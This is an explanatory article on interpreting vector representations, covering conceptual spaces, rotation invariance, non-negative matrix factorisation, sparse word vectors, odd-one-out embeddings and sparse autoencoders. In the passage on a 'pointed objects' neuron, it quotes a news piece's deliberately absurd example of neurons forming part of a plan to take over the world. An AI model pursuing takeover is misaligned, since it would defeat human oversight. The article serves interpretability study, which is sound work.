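# Interpretable dimensions, concept regions and verbal descriptions of vector representations

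## What makes a vector space interpretable?

A vector representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word, an object, an image or a text. Neural networks and many other learning systems store what they have learned in this form. Vectors suit training because an algorithm can adjust each number slightly and check whether the results improve, and because similar things can have similar vectors. But people can't tell what the numbers mean by reading them. A model's vector for the word *banana* may contain thousands of numbers, none of them labelled as sweetness or yellowness. This makes the model hard to explain too, which matters wherever someone has to check or justify its output. Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and logic have developed several families of methods that link vectors to words, rules and named qualities.

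Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares a word vector to longitude and latitude. Two numbers locate a point on the earth's surface, and a few thousand locate a word in a "word space", where *cat* and *dog* are close together. Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a vector for Rome. But a single coordinate of a word vector usually tells us little by itself, whereas a town's latitude is enough to guess how cold its winters are. Bouraoui, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2022), in *Integrating Ontologies and Vector Space Embeddings using Conceptual Spaces*, state more generally that the dimensions of learned vector spaces do not normally match meaningful properties.

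Language models also compute new vectors as they run. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them to numbers and passes these through successive layers of artificial neurons, as Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes. The vector that one layer computes for one token is called an activation. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a network with three neurons, in which texts about cats might produce an average activation of (0.8, 0, 0.35). This is a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

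### Four foods and a rotation

A two-dimensional example shows why coordinates tend to have no meaning. We can score four foods for sweetness and sourness, plot each as a point, and rotate the plot by 45 degrees around the origin, which moves a food at (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| Food | Sweetness | Sourness | Rotated axis A | Rotated axis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | 9 | 1 | 5.66 | 7.07 |
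| Banana | 7 | 2 | 3.54 | 6.36 |
| Cucumber | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 2.83 |
| Lemon | 2 | 9 | −4.95 | 7.78 |

The rotation leaves every distance unchanged. Honey and banana are still 2.24 apart, banana and cucumber 5, cucumber and lemon 7, and honey and lemon 10.63. But axis A now measures sweetness minus sourness and axis B measures their sum, both divided by √2, so neither axis measures sweetness or sourness alone. On axis B, lemon ranks first and honey a close second, which matches the ranking for neither quality.

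A charitable reader could still name these axes "more sweet than sour" and "strength of taste", but only because the angle happens to be 45 degrees. After a rotation of 20 degrees, one axis would be 0.94 times the sweetness minus 0.34 times the sourness, a mixture we have no word for. In a space with a thousand dimensions, each rotated axis can mix a thousand qualities.

So a method that receives only the distances between foods cannot distinguish the original axes from any of the infinitely many rotated ones. This is a practical problem because, according to *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2025), most work on such spaces in cognitive science has started from people's judgements of how similar two colours, sounds or tastes are. These judgements can place honey near banana and far from lemon, but someone needs other information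 to identify which direction corresponds to sweetness.

Rotation preserves the straight-line (Euclidean) distances above, but it changes Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. By that measure, the rotation moves banana and cucumber from 5 apart to 7.07, and honey and lemon from 15 to 11.31. If people's sense of similarity follows Manhattan distance for some pair of qualities, then similarity data do carry information about the axes.

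The same freedom exists inside a neural network. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If we rotate the input with a rotation R and replace W by WR⁻¹, the output is WR⁻¹Rx = Wx, as before. Two networks can therefore behave identically even when their coordinates have nothing in common, so researchers usually compare models by their patterns of similarity. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) did this for a range of language models and found that the better-performing ones share more of their relational structure, meaning which concepts lie close to which.

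The argument does not always hold in real networks. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the residual stream, the vector that every layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads from and adds to. In theory its coordinates should have no special status, but in trained models some of them stand out. The researchers tentatively attribute this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

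Individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful, because a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves lemon's original coordinates (2, 9) unchanged, but it changes the rotated coordinates (−4.95, 7.78) to (0, 7.78). Rotating that point back gives (5.5, 5.5), a food that is equally sweet and sour. The choice of axes therefore changes the computation, so training can favour some axes over others. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that descriptions of a model's computation in terms of these neurons are as sparse as those using sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that researchers train to find better axes.

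In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further and argued that most neurons have one main meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata put the share at about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model; in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, the estimate is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. The blogger thezvi welcomed the work in *I Can See Everything* but pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the claim that individual coordinates mean nothing is now much safer for word embeddings and the residual stream than for neurons.

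After the rotation, sweetness no longer lies along any one axis, but it can still be recovered. Multiplying a food's positions on axes A and B by 0.71 and adding the results gives its original sweetness, which is 9 for honey and 7 for banana. Sweetness is now a direction, meaning a line through the space onto which one can project objects' vectors to rank them.

### Conceptual spaces

In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed conceptual spaces, whose axes have meanings from the outset. Objects are points, as in an embedding, and each axis is a quality dimension, which measures a single quality such as sweetness, size or hue. Dimensions that belong together form a domain. Hue, saturation and brightness make up the colour domain, because nobody can picture a hue without also giving it some saturation and brightness. Size forms a domain of its own. Gärdenfors calls dimensions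 that can't be pictured separately integral, and the rest separable. Bouraoui and colleagues note that Euclidean distance normally suits integral dimensions and Manhattan distance separable ones. The exception to the rotation argument therefore applies only between domains.

Properties are regions. "Sweet" might cover every point of the taste domain with a sweetness of at least 6, which takes in honey and banana and leaves out the other two foods. Gärdenfors's central claim is that a natural property, the kind for which people tend to have a word, occupies a convex region of one domain. Let D be a domain and R a region in it. R is convex if, for all points a, b and c in D,

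a ∈ R and c ∈ R and b lies between a and c ⟹ b ∈ R.

In an ordinary Euclidean space, "between" means on the straight line from a to c, so the condition is that for any x and y in R and any number t from 0 to 1, the point tx + (1 − t)y is also in R. The region for "sweet" meets this condition, since everything between honey and banana is at least as sweet as banana. The region for "very sweet or very sour" does not, because it contains honey and lemon but not the point halfway between them, (5.5, 5), which is only moderately sweet and moderately sour. The more general wording with "between" covers domains such as colour, where hue runs in a circle and a straight line may not be available. Researchers dispute whether natural properties are convex, which is an empirical question.

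Concepts usually span several domains. For Gärdenfors, *apple* is a set of regions, one in each domain, such as taste, colour and shape, together with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the regions correlate (green apples tend to be sour). The weights change with context, so taste matters more to a cook, while colour and shape matter more to someone painting a still life.

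A plain embedding readily gives an object's nearest neighbours, but not much else without further training. With the added structure of a conceptual space, one can also list an object's properties by checking which regions contain its point, tell whether two concepts exclude each other by checking whether their regions overlap, and rank objects on a quality by comparing one coordinate. Regions can also represent rules. In an example from Bouraoui and colleagues, the rule that all mammals are vertebrates holds because the region for *mammal* lies inside the region for *vertebrate*.

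Schockaert (2018), in *Knowledge Representation with Conceptual Spaces*, gives examples from film. A suitable space would let users search for films that resemble *Jurassic Park* only in their cinematography, films that are scarier but otherwise similar, or 1990s thrillers about dinosaurs. A standard film embedding may well contain the same information, and a recommender system with enough labelled examples can learn to use it, but the embedding offers no direct way to run such searches.

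Such a space is hard to obtain. The most reliable method is to have people rate objects on named qualities, but this is slow. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert, 2023) used a real counterpart of the four-food example, a set of 590 foods that a panel of twelve assessors had scored for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, umami and fattiness. The assessors trained for 55 hours and then spent eight months scoring. To test whether language models could replace them, Chatterjee and colleagues ranked the foods by the probability a model assigned to the word "sweet" after a phrase such as "apple tastes". The largest GPT-3 model reached a rank correlation of 0.55 with the panel on sweetness. It ranked cooked green cabbage 49th and a cracker with Nutella 324th, while the panel ranked them 512th and 5th.

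Models have since become far better at this. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models rated 751 English nouns on 14 named dimensions, one of them taste and smell. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, close to the ceiling of about 0.78 set by human disagreement. When the task was to generate properties for words, the same leading models reached only about 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.97. Rating a word on a named property is evidently much easier for models than generating the property. Good ratings show that the information is somewhere in the model, but not that any coordinate of its activations holds it.

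### Dimensions, regions and links to words

Few learning systems produce a full conceptual space, but many methods recover part of one. *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Amel, 2019) surveys these methods under the heading of conceptual spaces. (Kay R. Amel is the pen name of a French working group on reasoning and learning.) The survey describes attempts to make three kinds of things interpretable.

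Dimensions have had the most attention. Some methods build a space whose axes are readable from the start, either by factorising a table of data into non-negative parts or by training a neural network to assign a separate axis to each independent way in which the data vary, which is called a disentangled representation. These methods need something other than distances to overcome the rotation problem. Amel cites a similar general result, that disentangled dimensions cannot be learned from unlabelled examples without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Other methods leave the axes as they are and look for meaningful directions, like the slanted line that recovered sweetness above. These directions need not be at right angles to one another, which is useful because properties can overlap, as when scary films are also violent.

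Regions represent properties and concepts. A researcher can fit a region to the known instances of a concept or learn one directly for each word. Rotating the space doesn't undermine this representation, because the region rotates with its points. A convex region also stays convex, because rotation keeps straight lines straight.

Links to language attach a description to a vector as a whole. Amel's examples are systems that connect word vectors with dictionary definitions, and images with captions. The individual axes don't need to mean anything, so these links can work in spaces where a search for readable dimensions fails. However, the description doesn't show which part of the vector led to which word.

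### Readable and faithful

"Interpretable" has two senses that writers often confuse. A representation is readable if a person can look at a dimension, region or description and understand what it stands for, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model uses to reach its output. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but not readable.

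The opposite failure, a readable explanation that misdescribes the network, is easier to miss. Suppose a network picks out foods for a dessert and accepts any food that scores above 2 on rotated axis A. Honey (5.66) and banana (3.54) pass, while cucumber and lemon do not. An analyst trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, finds that it recovers sweetness without error, and concludes that the network accepts foods with a sweetness above 6. This explanation fits all four foods, but it wrongly predicts that the network will accept an unripe banana with sweetness 7 and sourness 6. The network rejects the unripe banana because its sourness lowers its score on axis A to 0.71. The probe showed that the activations contain sweetness, but not whether the network uses sweetness by itself. Testing that requires changing the input or the activation and observing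 the output.

Amel reports the same failure in widely used explanation methods, which describe a model's behaviour around one example. Other inputs often fit the explanation but get a different prediction. The survey also describes two ways of using a readable space to explain a model, which carry this risk to different degrees. One is to train a network as usual and then approximate it with rules over readable features. The rules may be clear and still be wrong about the unripe banana. The other is to extract the readable features first and train a new model on those alone. The new model can use nothing else, so an explanation in terms of those features is at least based on the right features, but it doesn't explain the original network.

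One neuron in a full-scale image model responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of pointed objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This makes the neuron easier to interpret, but Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability at Google DeepMind, worries that such a reading may capture only part of what a neuron does. In the Hindustan Times article's deliberately absurd example, the neuron for pointed objects might, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world.

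## How does non-negative matrix factorisation yield readable dimensions?

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) takes a table of numbers, none of them negative, and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables of the same kind. The original table might hold the brightness of each pixel in a set of photographs, or the number of times each word occurs in each document. Suppose that a table V has n rows, one per word, and m columns, one per document. The aim is to find a table W with n rows and r columns, and a table H with r rows and m columns, such that

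V ≈ WH, with no negative entry in V, W or H.

Each column of W is a building block, such as a group of words that tend to occur together. Each column of H gives the amount of every block in one document, so the document is described by r numbers instead of n. Each of the r numbers is a coordinate on a new axis. To find out what an axis means, a reader looks at the largest entries in its column of W.

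### Why a ban on subtraction gives parts

A table of three recipes shows what the ban on negative numbers does.

| | Shortbread | Pickle | Sweet-and-sour sauce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Butter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vinegar | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two blocks reproduce this table exactly. The first contains sugar and butter, (1, 1, 0), and the second contains only vinegar, (0, 0, 1). Shortbread uses the first block, pickle uses the second, and the sauce is the sum of both.

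Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to compress a table, allows negative numbers and requires its components to be at right angles. Applied to the raw recipe table, it gives components proportional to (1, 1, 0.73) and (1, 1, −2.73), neither of which matches a mixture a cook would use. These also reproduce the table exactly, but only through cancellation. Shortbread is 0.79 of the first component plus 0.21 of the second, so the first adds 0.58 units of vinegar and the second removes them. Pickle is 0.29 of the first minus 0.29 of the second, which cancels the sugar and butter.

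In an exact NMF, no block can remove vinegar that another block has added. A block that contains vinegar therefore can't contribute to shortbread, which has none, and in general a block can contribute to an item only if the item has everything in the block. This pushes blocks towards small sets of things that occur together.

### The multiplicative updates

Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a simple way to compute W and H. Their main measure of error is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of V and WH. The algorithm starts from positive numbers and alternates between two updates (ᵀ marks a table with its rows and columns swapped):

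H ← H × (WᵀV) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (VHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The multiplication by the fraction and the division within it work entry by entry, while the products inside the brackets are ordinary matrix products. In the H update, the numerator measures how strongly a block matches an item in the data, and the denominator measures how strongly it matches the current reconstruction of that item. If the reconstruction contains too little of the block, the fraction exceeds 1 and the entry grows. If the fit is perfect, the fraction is 1 and nothing changes. Since the algorithm only multiplies by non-negative numbers, no entry can become negative.

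For the recipes, we can start with every entry of H set to 1 and with blocks (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Every entry of WH is then 3, which is far too large. For the amount of block 1 in shortbread, the top of the fraction is 2×1 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 4 and the bottom is 2×3 + 2×3 + 1×3 = 15, so the new amount is 4/15, or 0.27. Updating all of H cuts the squared error from 51 to 1.08, and then updating W cuts it to 1.00.

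| | Start | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (sugar, butter, vinegar) | 2, 2, 1 | 2.22, 2.22, 0.77 |
| Block 2 (sugar, butter, vinegar) | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Block 1 in shortbread, pickle, sauce | 1, 1, 1 | 0.27, 0.07, 0.33 |
| Block 2 in shortbread, pickle, sauce | 1, 1, 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.33 |
| Squared error | 51 | 1.00 |

Block 1 already has less vinegar and more sugar and butter. With further rounds, the error slowly falls to zero and the blocks approach multiples of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

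Lee and Seung proved that no update can increase the error. At each step they construct a simpler curve that lies on or above the error everywhere and touches it at the current point. The update moves to the lowest point of that curve, where the true error can't be higher than it was. The updates aren't guaranteed to find the best factorisation, because the problem is convex in W alone and in H alone but not in both together. Runs from different starting points can therefore end at different factorisations.

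### Faces and an encyclopaedia

In 1999, two years before the paper on algorithms, the same researchers compared NMF with PCA and vector quantisation, which represents each item by a single prototype. They used 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, and gave every method 49 components. Vector quantisation produced whole faces, and PCA produced ghostly whole faces with positive and negative regions. The NMF components looked like parts of faces, with several versions of mouths, noses and other features in different positions.

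They also applied NMF to 30,991 encyclopaedia articles, using a vocabulary of 15,276 words and 200 components. The article on the United States Constitution combined a component headed by *court*, *government* and *council* with another headed by *president*, *served* and *governor*. The word *lead* had a high value in one component alongside *metal*, *copper* and *steel*, and in another alongside *person*, *rules* and *law*. A word can thus belong to several components, one for each of its meanings, which is harder if each word has to go into one cluster.

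The ban on subtraction makes parts more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Hoyer reproduced the face result in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), but on a second database, in which the faces were less well aligned, the components were whole faces instead of parts. On small patches of natural scenes, NMF found round blobs instead of the edges and lines that image researchers expected.

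### Setting the sparseness

Hoyer's remedy was to control sparseness directly. For a vector with n entries, let L1 be the sum of their absolute values and L2 the square root of the sum of their squares. Then

sparseness = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1).

With four entries, √n is 2 and the denominator is 1. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has L1 = L2 = 1 and a sparseness of 1. For (1, 1, 0, 0), L1/L2 is 2/√2, or about 1.41, so the sparseness is 0.59. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 4/2, or 2, so the sparseness is 0. Multiplying a vector by a nonzero constant doesn't change its sparseness.

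*A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) still uses the measure because it does not depend on scale, though the paper notes that it arguably captures skewness more than sparsity. For example, the vector (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 0.97 even though none of its entries is zero.

To impose a chosen sparseness, Hoyer's algorithm takes a small step that reduces the error and then replaces each column of W (or row of H) with the nearest non-negative vector that has the required L1 and L2. For example, the column (5, 3, 1, 1) has an L1 of 10, an L2 of 6 and a sparseness of 0.33. For a sparseness of 0.6 at the same L2, its entries must add up to 8.4. The algorithm subtracts 0.4 from each entry to reach this total, then scales up each entry's difference from the average of 2.1 until L2 is 6 again, which gives about (5.33, 2.75, 0.16, 0.16). If any entry becomes negative,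 the algorithm fixes it at zero and repeats the steps with the others. In Hoyer's tests, this never took more than 10 rounds, even for vectors with 10,000 entries.

NMF also split the badly aligned faces into local features when the sparseness of the components was set high enough. But the user has to decide where to require sparseness. When Hoyer instead required each component to appear strongly in only a few images, NMF returned whole faces even for the well-aligned set. Hoyer gives the example of a doctor who factorises a table of patients' symptoms. Most diseases are rare, so the doctor may want each disease to affect few patients, but one disease can cause many symptoms. The same table can therefore yield different readable parts, depending on what the user assumes about the data.

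### When is the answer unique?

As the previous section showed, distances can't distinguish meaningful axes from rotated ones. Unrestricted factorisation has the same problem, because for any invertible table Q, replacing W by WQ and H by Q⁻¹H leaves the product unchanged. Non-negativity excludes most choices of Q. For example, it rules out the 45-degree rotation of the four foods, which gave lemon a coordinate of −4.95. One can still always renumber the blocks, or double a block and halve its amounts, but these changes are harmless.

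Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), asked when NMF has only one solution, apart from reordering and rescaling the blocks. In their geometric treatment, each block defines a ray from the origin, and the non-negative combinations of the blocks form a cone. NMF has to find a cone with r edges, one for each block, that contains every data point and no points with negative coordinates. If all the data are strictly positive, there is space between the data and the boundary of the non-negative region, so many different cones fit.

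NMF doesn't give a unique pair of axes for the four foods, because each has some sweetness and some sourness. The axes "sweetness" and "sourness" reproduce their scores exactly, but so do the axes "honey" and "lemon". For example, banana is 0.75 of honey plus 0.14 of lemon, and cucumber is 0.18 of honey plus 0.20 of lemon. Since both pairs fit equally well, NMF can return either. If we add sugar, which has zero sourness, and vinegar, which has zero sweetness, those zeros leave pure sweetness and pure sourness as the only pair that fits exactly.

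Donoho and Stodden proved that the factorisation is unique for collections of images that meet three conditions. First, every image is a sum of parts in particular positions. Second, each part in each position has at least one pixel that is non-zero only when that part is in that position, a condition called separability (unrelated to Gärdenfors's separable dimensions). Third, the collection includes every combination of positions. Given the right r, any exact factorisation of such a collection recovers the true parts.

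They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 combinations of limb and position, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso breaks the conditions because it is in every drawing. For example, each drawing shows the left arm in exactly one position, so adding the torso to all four left-arm components reproduces the drawings as well as giving the torso its own component.

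Few real datasets contain every combination of parts. Separability is more plausible, particularly for text, where a topic often has a few words that hardly occur elsewhere. It also makes the computation easier. Algorithms can find an exact factorisation of separable data in time polynomial in n, m and r, whereas in general the time needed grows much more steeply with r.

The theorem also assumes that the user knows r, but in practice the user has to choose it. With r = 1, the recipe table yields one block proportional to (1, 1, 0.73), which blends all three ingredients. With r = 3, sugar, butter and vinegar can each have their own block, which reproduces the table perfectly but doesn't show which ingredients go together. Lee and Seung's rule of thumb is to keep (n + m)r below nm, so that W and H together hold fewer numbers than V. That still leaves a wide range of values, and changing r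 may merge or split topics.

### Sparse word vectors

In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell used non-negative factorisation to build word vectors, called non-negative sparse embeddings (NNSE), from a table of which words occur together. A vector with a few positive entries and many zeros resembles the way people describe things. Psychologists had found that people who list a thing's properties name a few that it has and seldom any that it lacks. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Pittsburgh, which people might describe by its bridges and erratic weather but not by its lack of a Statue of Liberty. *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018) extended NNSE to text and images together. The resulting vectors matched human similarity ratings about as well as dense vectors with more than 35 times as many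 dimensions.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished word vectors instead of counts. They approximated each vector x by Da, where D is a dictionary of directions shared by all words and a is the word's new vector. Training minimises the sum over all words of

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

plus a small penalty that keeps D from growing. The term ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a, and a larger λ drives more of them to zero. The new vectors are "overcomplete", meaning longer than the old ones. GloVe vectors, a popular kind of word embedding, went from 300 entries to 3,000, of which 91% were zero. Over seven language tasks and four kinds of word vector, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2. The main version allowed negative entries in a, and a variant excluded them.

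SPINE uses a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, for the same purpose. The network converts a 300-entry vector into 1,000 values between 0 and 1, one from each hidden unit, and is trained to rebuild the original vector from them. One penalty applies when a unit's average value over all words exceeds a target. This penalty alone doesn't guarantee sparse values, because a unit can meet a target of 0.5 by taking the value 0.5 for every word. A second penalty therefore adds z(1 − z) for each value z, which is zero only when z is 0 or 1.

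To check whether people can read the dimensions, both groups used the word intrusion test, which other researchers devised in 2009 for topic models. The experimenter takes the four words with the highest values on a dimension and adds an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that dimension that ranks in the top 10% of another. A judge sees the five words in random order and has to pick the intruder. In one of Faruqui and colleagues' examples, the intruder among *naval*, *industrial*, *technological*, *marine* and *identity* is *identity*. A judge who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

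| Word vectors | Faruqui and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues, from GloVe | Subramanian and colleagues, from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, dense | 57% | 23% | 26% |
| Sparse overcomplete | 71% | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | not tested | 68% | 75% |

The same method scores 71% in one study and 28% or 42% in the other, most likely because the studies chose dimensions differently. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance for each kind of vector, whereas Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 at random and also generated overcomplete vectors with 1,000 entries instead of 3,000. The random sample is more representative of a typical dimension, and on it ordinary word vectors do barely better than chance. SPINE's lead is large, but its developers had tuned it on an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words fit together, which is close to what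 the test measures. Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method on word similarity.

The more readable vectors did worse on some tasks. SPINE beat the original GloVe vectors on six of seven tasks but the original word2vec vectors on only three, and it lost to both on word similarity. With 2,000 or more dimensions, it became more readable but did much worse on the tasks. Giving every word its own dimension would make the vectors perfectly readable but nearly useless. With 500 dimensions, SPINE became less readable.

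The intrusion test also covers only the highest-scoring words on each dimension. A reader can't tell from four coherent words what a middling value means, or whether the fiftieth word on the list still fits the label.

### Dimensions from odd-one-out judgements

Researchers can apply the same constraints to what people do instead of what they write. In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (an example from *VICE*, 2022), and picks the one least like the other two. The third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people may pair tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but milk with wine when the third is wine.

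The method for turning these choices into dimensions is the sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object a vector of non-negative numbers. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, which one gets by multiplying the values on each dimension and adding up the results. The probability that people pair objects i and j when the third is k is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

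Suppose the two dimensions are food and drink, with tomato at (1, 0), milk and wine at (1, 1), and table at (0, 0). Among tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and the other pairs have 0, so the model pairs tomato with milk 58% of the time. If wine replaces table, milk and wine have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs have 1. The model then pairs milk with wine 58% of the time and tomato with milk only 21%, although the vectors for tomato and milk have not changed.

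Training adjusts the vectors to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the sum of all entries. A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the judgements alone can't determine the axes. As in NMF, the axes must instead come from the ban on negative numbers and the penalty, which favours zeros. The penalty also shrinks unneeded dimensions to zero, so researchers don't have to choose the exact number in advance.

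*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to about 1.46 million judgements of 1,854 objects and obtained 49 dimensions. Some concern appearance and others meaning. *From fluffy to valuable*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, lists being natural, valuable or able to move as examples of candidate dimensions. The dataset has since grown to 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). This is under half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets. The larger dataset gave 66 dimensions, including "red", "round" and "animal-related". *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual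 system* used these dimensions to predict brain responses to pictures. *Core dimensions of human material perception* obtained 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgements of photographs of materials.

No model can predict such choices perfectly, because people disagree. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* puts the highest achievable accuracy at about 68%, compared with 33% for guessing.

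A person or a language model names each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest values on it, though not every dimension has a clear theme to name. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), three language models described 1,059 dimensions from grids of 64 images. For one grid, all three reported round objects, often with a metallic finish. For another, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash reported that no single theme connected the images.

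### Judgements from language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave AI models the odd-one-out task and collected 4.7 million judgements of the same 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process images. SPoSE produced 66 dimensions for each model. Many were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", and the spaces grouped objects much as the human one did. The spaces also matched activity in human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the human dimensions to bring multimodal models closer to human judgements.

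Du and colleagues show that the models' choices have a simple and familiar structure. They take their result as strong evidence that the models' own representations of objects resemble ours in important respects. But SPoSE receives only the choices, so its dimensions summarise a table of answers, just as NMF's components summarise a table of pixels or word counts. A program that stored the 4.7 million answers and looked them up would yield the same 66 dimensions, even though nothing inside it would correspond to "animal-related".

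There is also evidence that a model's answers don't always reflect a single underlying space. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) derived spaces from GPT-3's feature lists, triplet judgements and pair ratings. The space from its triplets accounted for 80% of the variance in distances derived from human triplets. But GPT-3's spaces agreed much less well with one another, sharing less than half their variance in some comparisons, whereas people's spaces were similar across tasks. Odd-one-out judgements alone couldn't reveal this inconsistency, because they come from only one task. GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

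## Does factorising a network's activations find the features it uses?

An odd-one-out experiment gives researchers only a model's answers. Researchers who can run the model can also record its activations, put them in a table with one column per token, and factorise the table. They hope each block will correspond to a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. But factorisation returns blocks for any table, so a readable block isn't enough to show that the network uses a corresponding feature.

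Most of this work concerns the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons. For an input vector h, an MLP computes

a = σ(W_in h)

MLP(h) = W_out a = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here σ is a nonlinear function, aᵢ is the value of neuron i, and vᵢ is the i-th column of W_out. Each neuron therefore adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's value. If every neuron stood for one concept, the neurons would already provide interpretable axes, and factorising the activations would be unnecessary.

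### Why researchers turned away from single neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to animal faces and car fronts. If it responded to something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, other sleek things should activate it too. According to *What are polysemantic neurons*, researchers generated images that strongly activate neurons of this kind and found cats and cars, but no snakes or ferrets, which are also sleek.

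The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible reason for it.

Suppose two neurons represent five concepts. The network can give the concepts five evenly spaced directions, 72 degrees apart, and detect a concept by projecting the activation onto its direction. When one concept is present, it scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.31. But if the first and third concepts occur together, the sum of their vectors points in the second direction. The second concept, which is absent, scores 0.62, and the two that are present score 0.19 each. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a mix-up of this kind, in which a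 dog and a heart together look like an apple. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, as they are in language.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are in superposition, the useful axes are directions that outnumber the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the standard version as follows. For an activation x, an encoder computes a sparse code a, and a decoder rebuilds x from it:

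z = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = max(z, 0), entry by entry

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The b terms are learned offsets. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary, and each entry of a gives the amount of one dictionary direction in x. Training minimises the total over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The second term penalises large codes, as with the sparse word vectors of 2015. A popular variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code.

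| | NMF | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Table V, no negative entries | Activations x, either sign |
| Directions | Columns of W, no negative entries | Columns of W_dec, either sign |
| Amounts | Table H, no negative entries | Code a, no negative entries |
| How it finds the amounts | Repeated updates for the items in the table | One pass through the encoder for any input |
| Source of sparse amounts | Zeros in the data, or an added constraint | The penalty λ‖a‖₁, or Top-K |
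| Number of directions | Usually fewer than the coordinates | Usually more than the coordinates |

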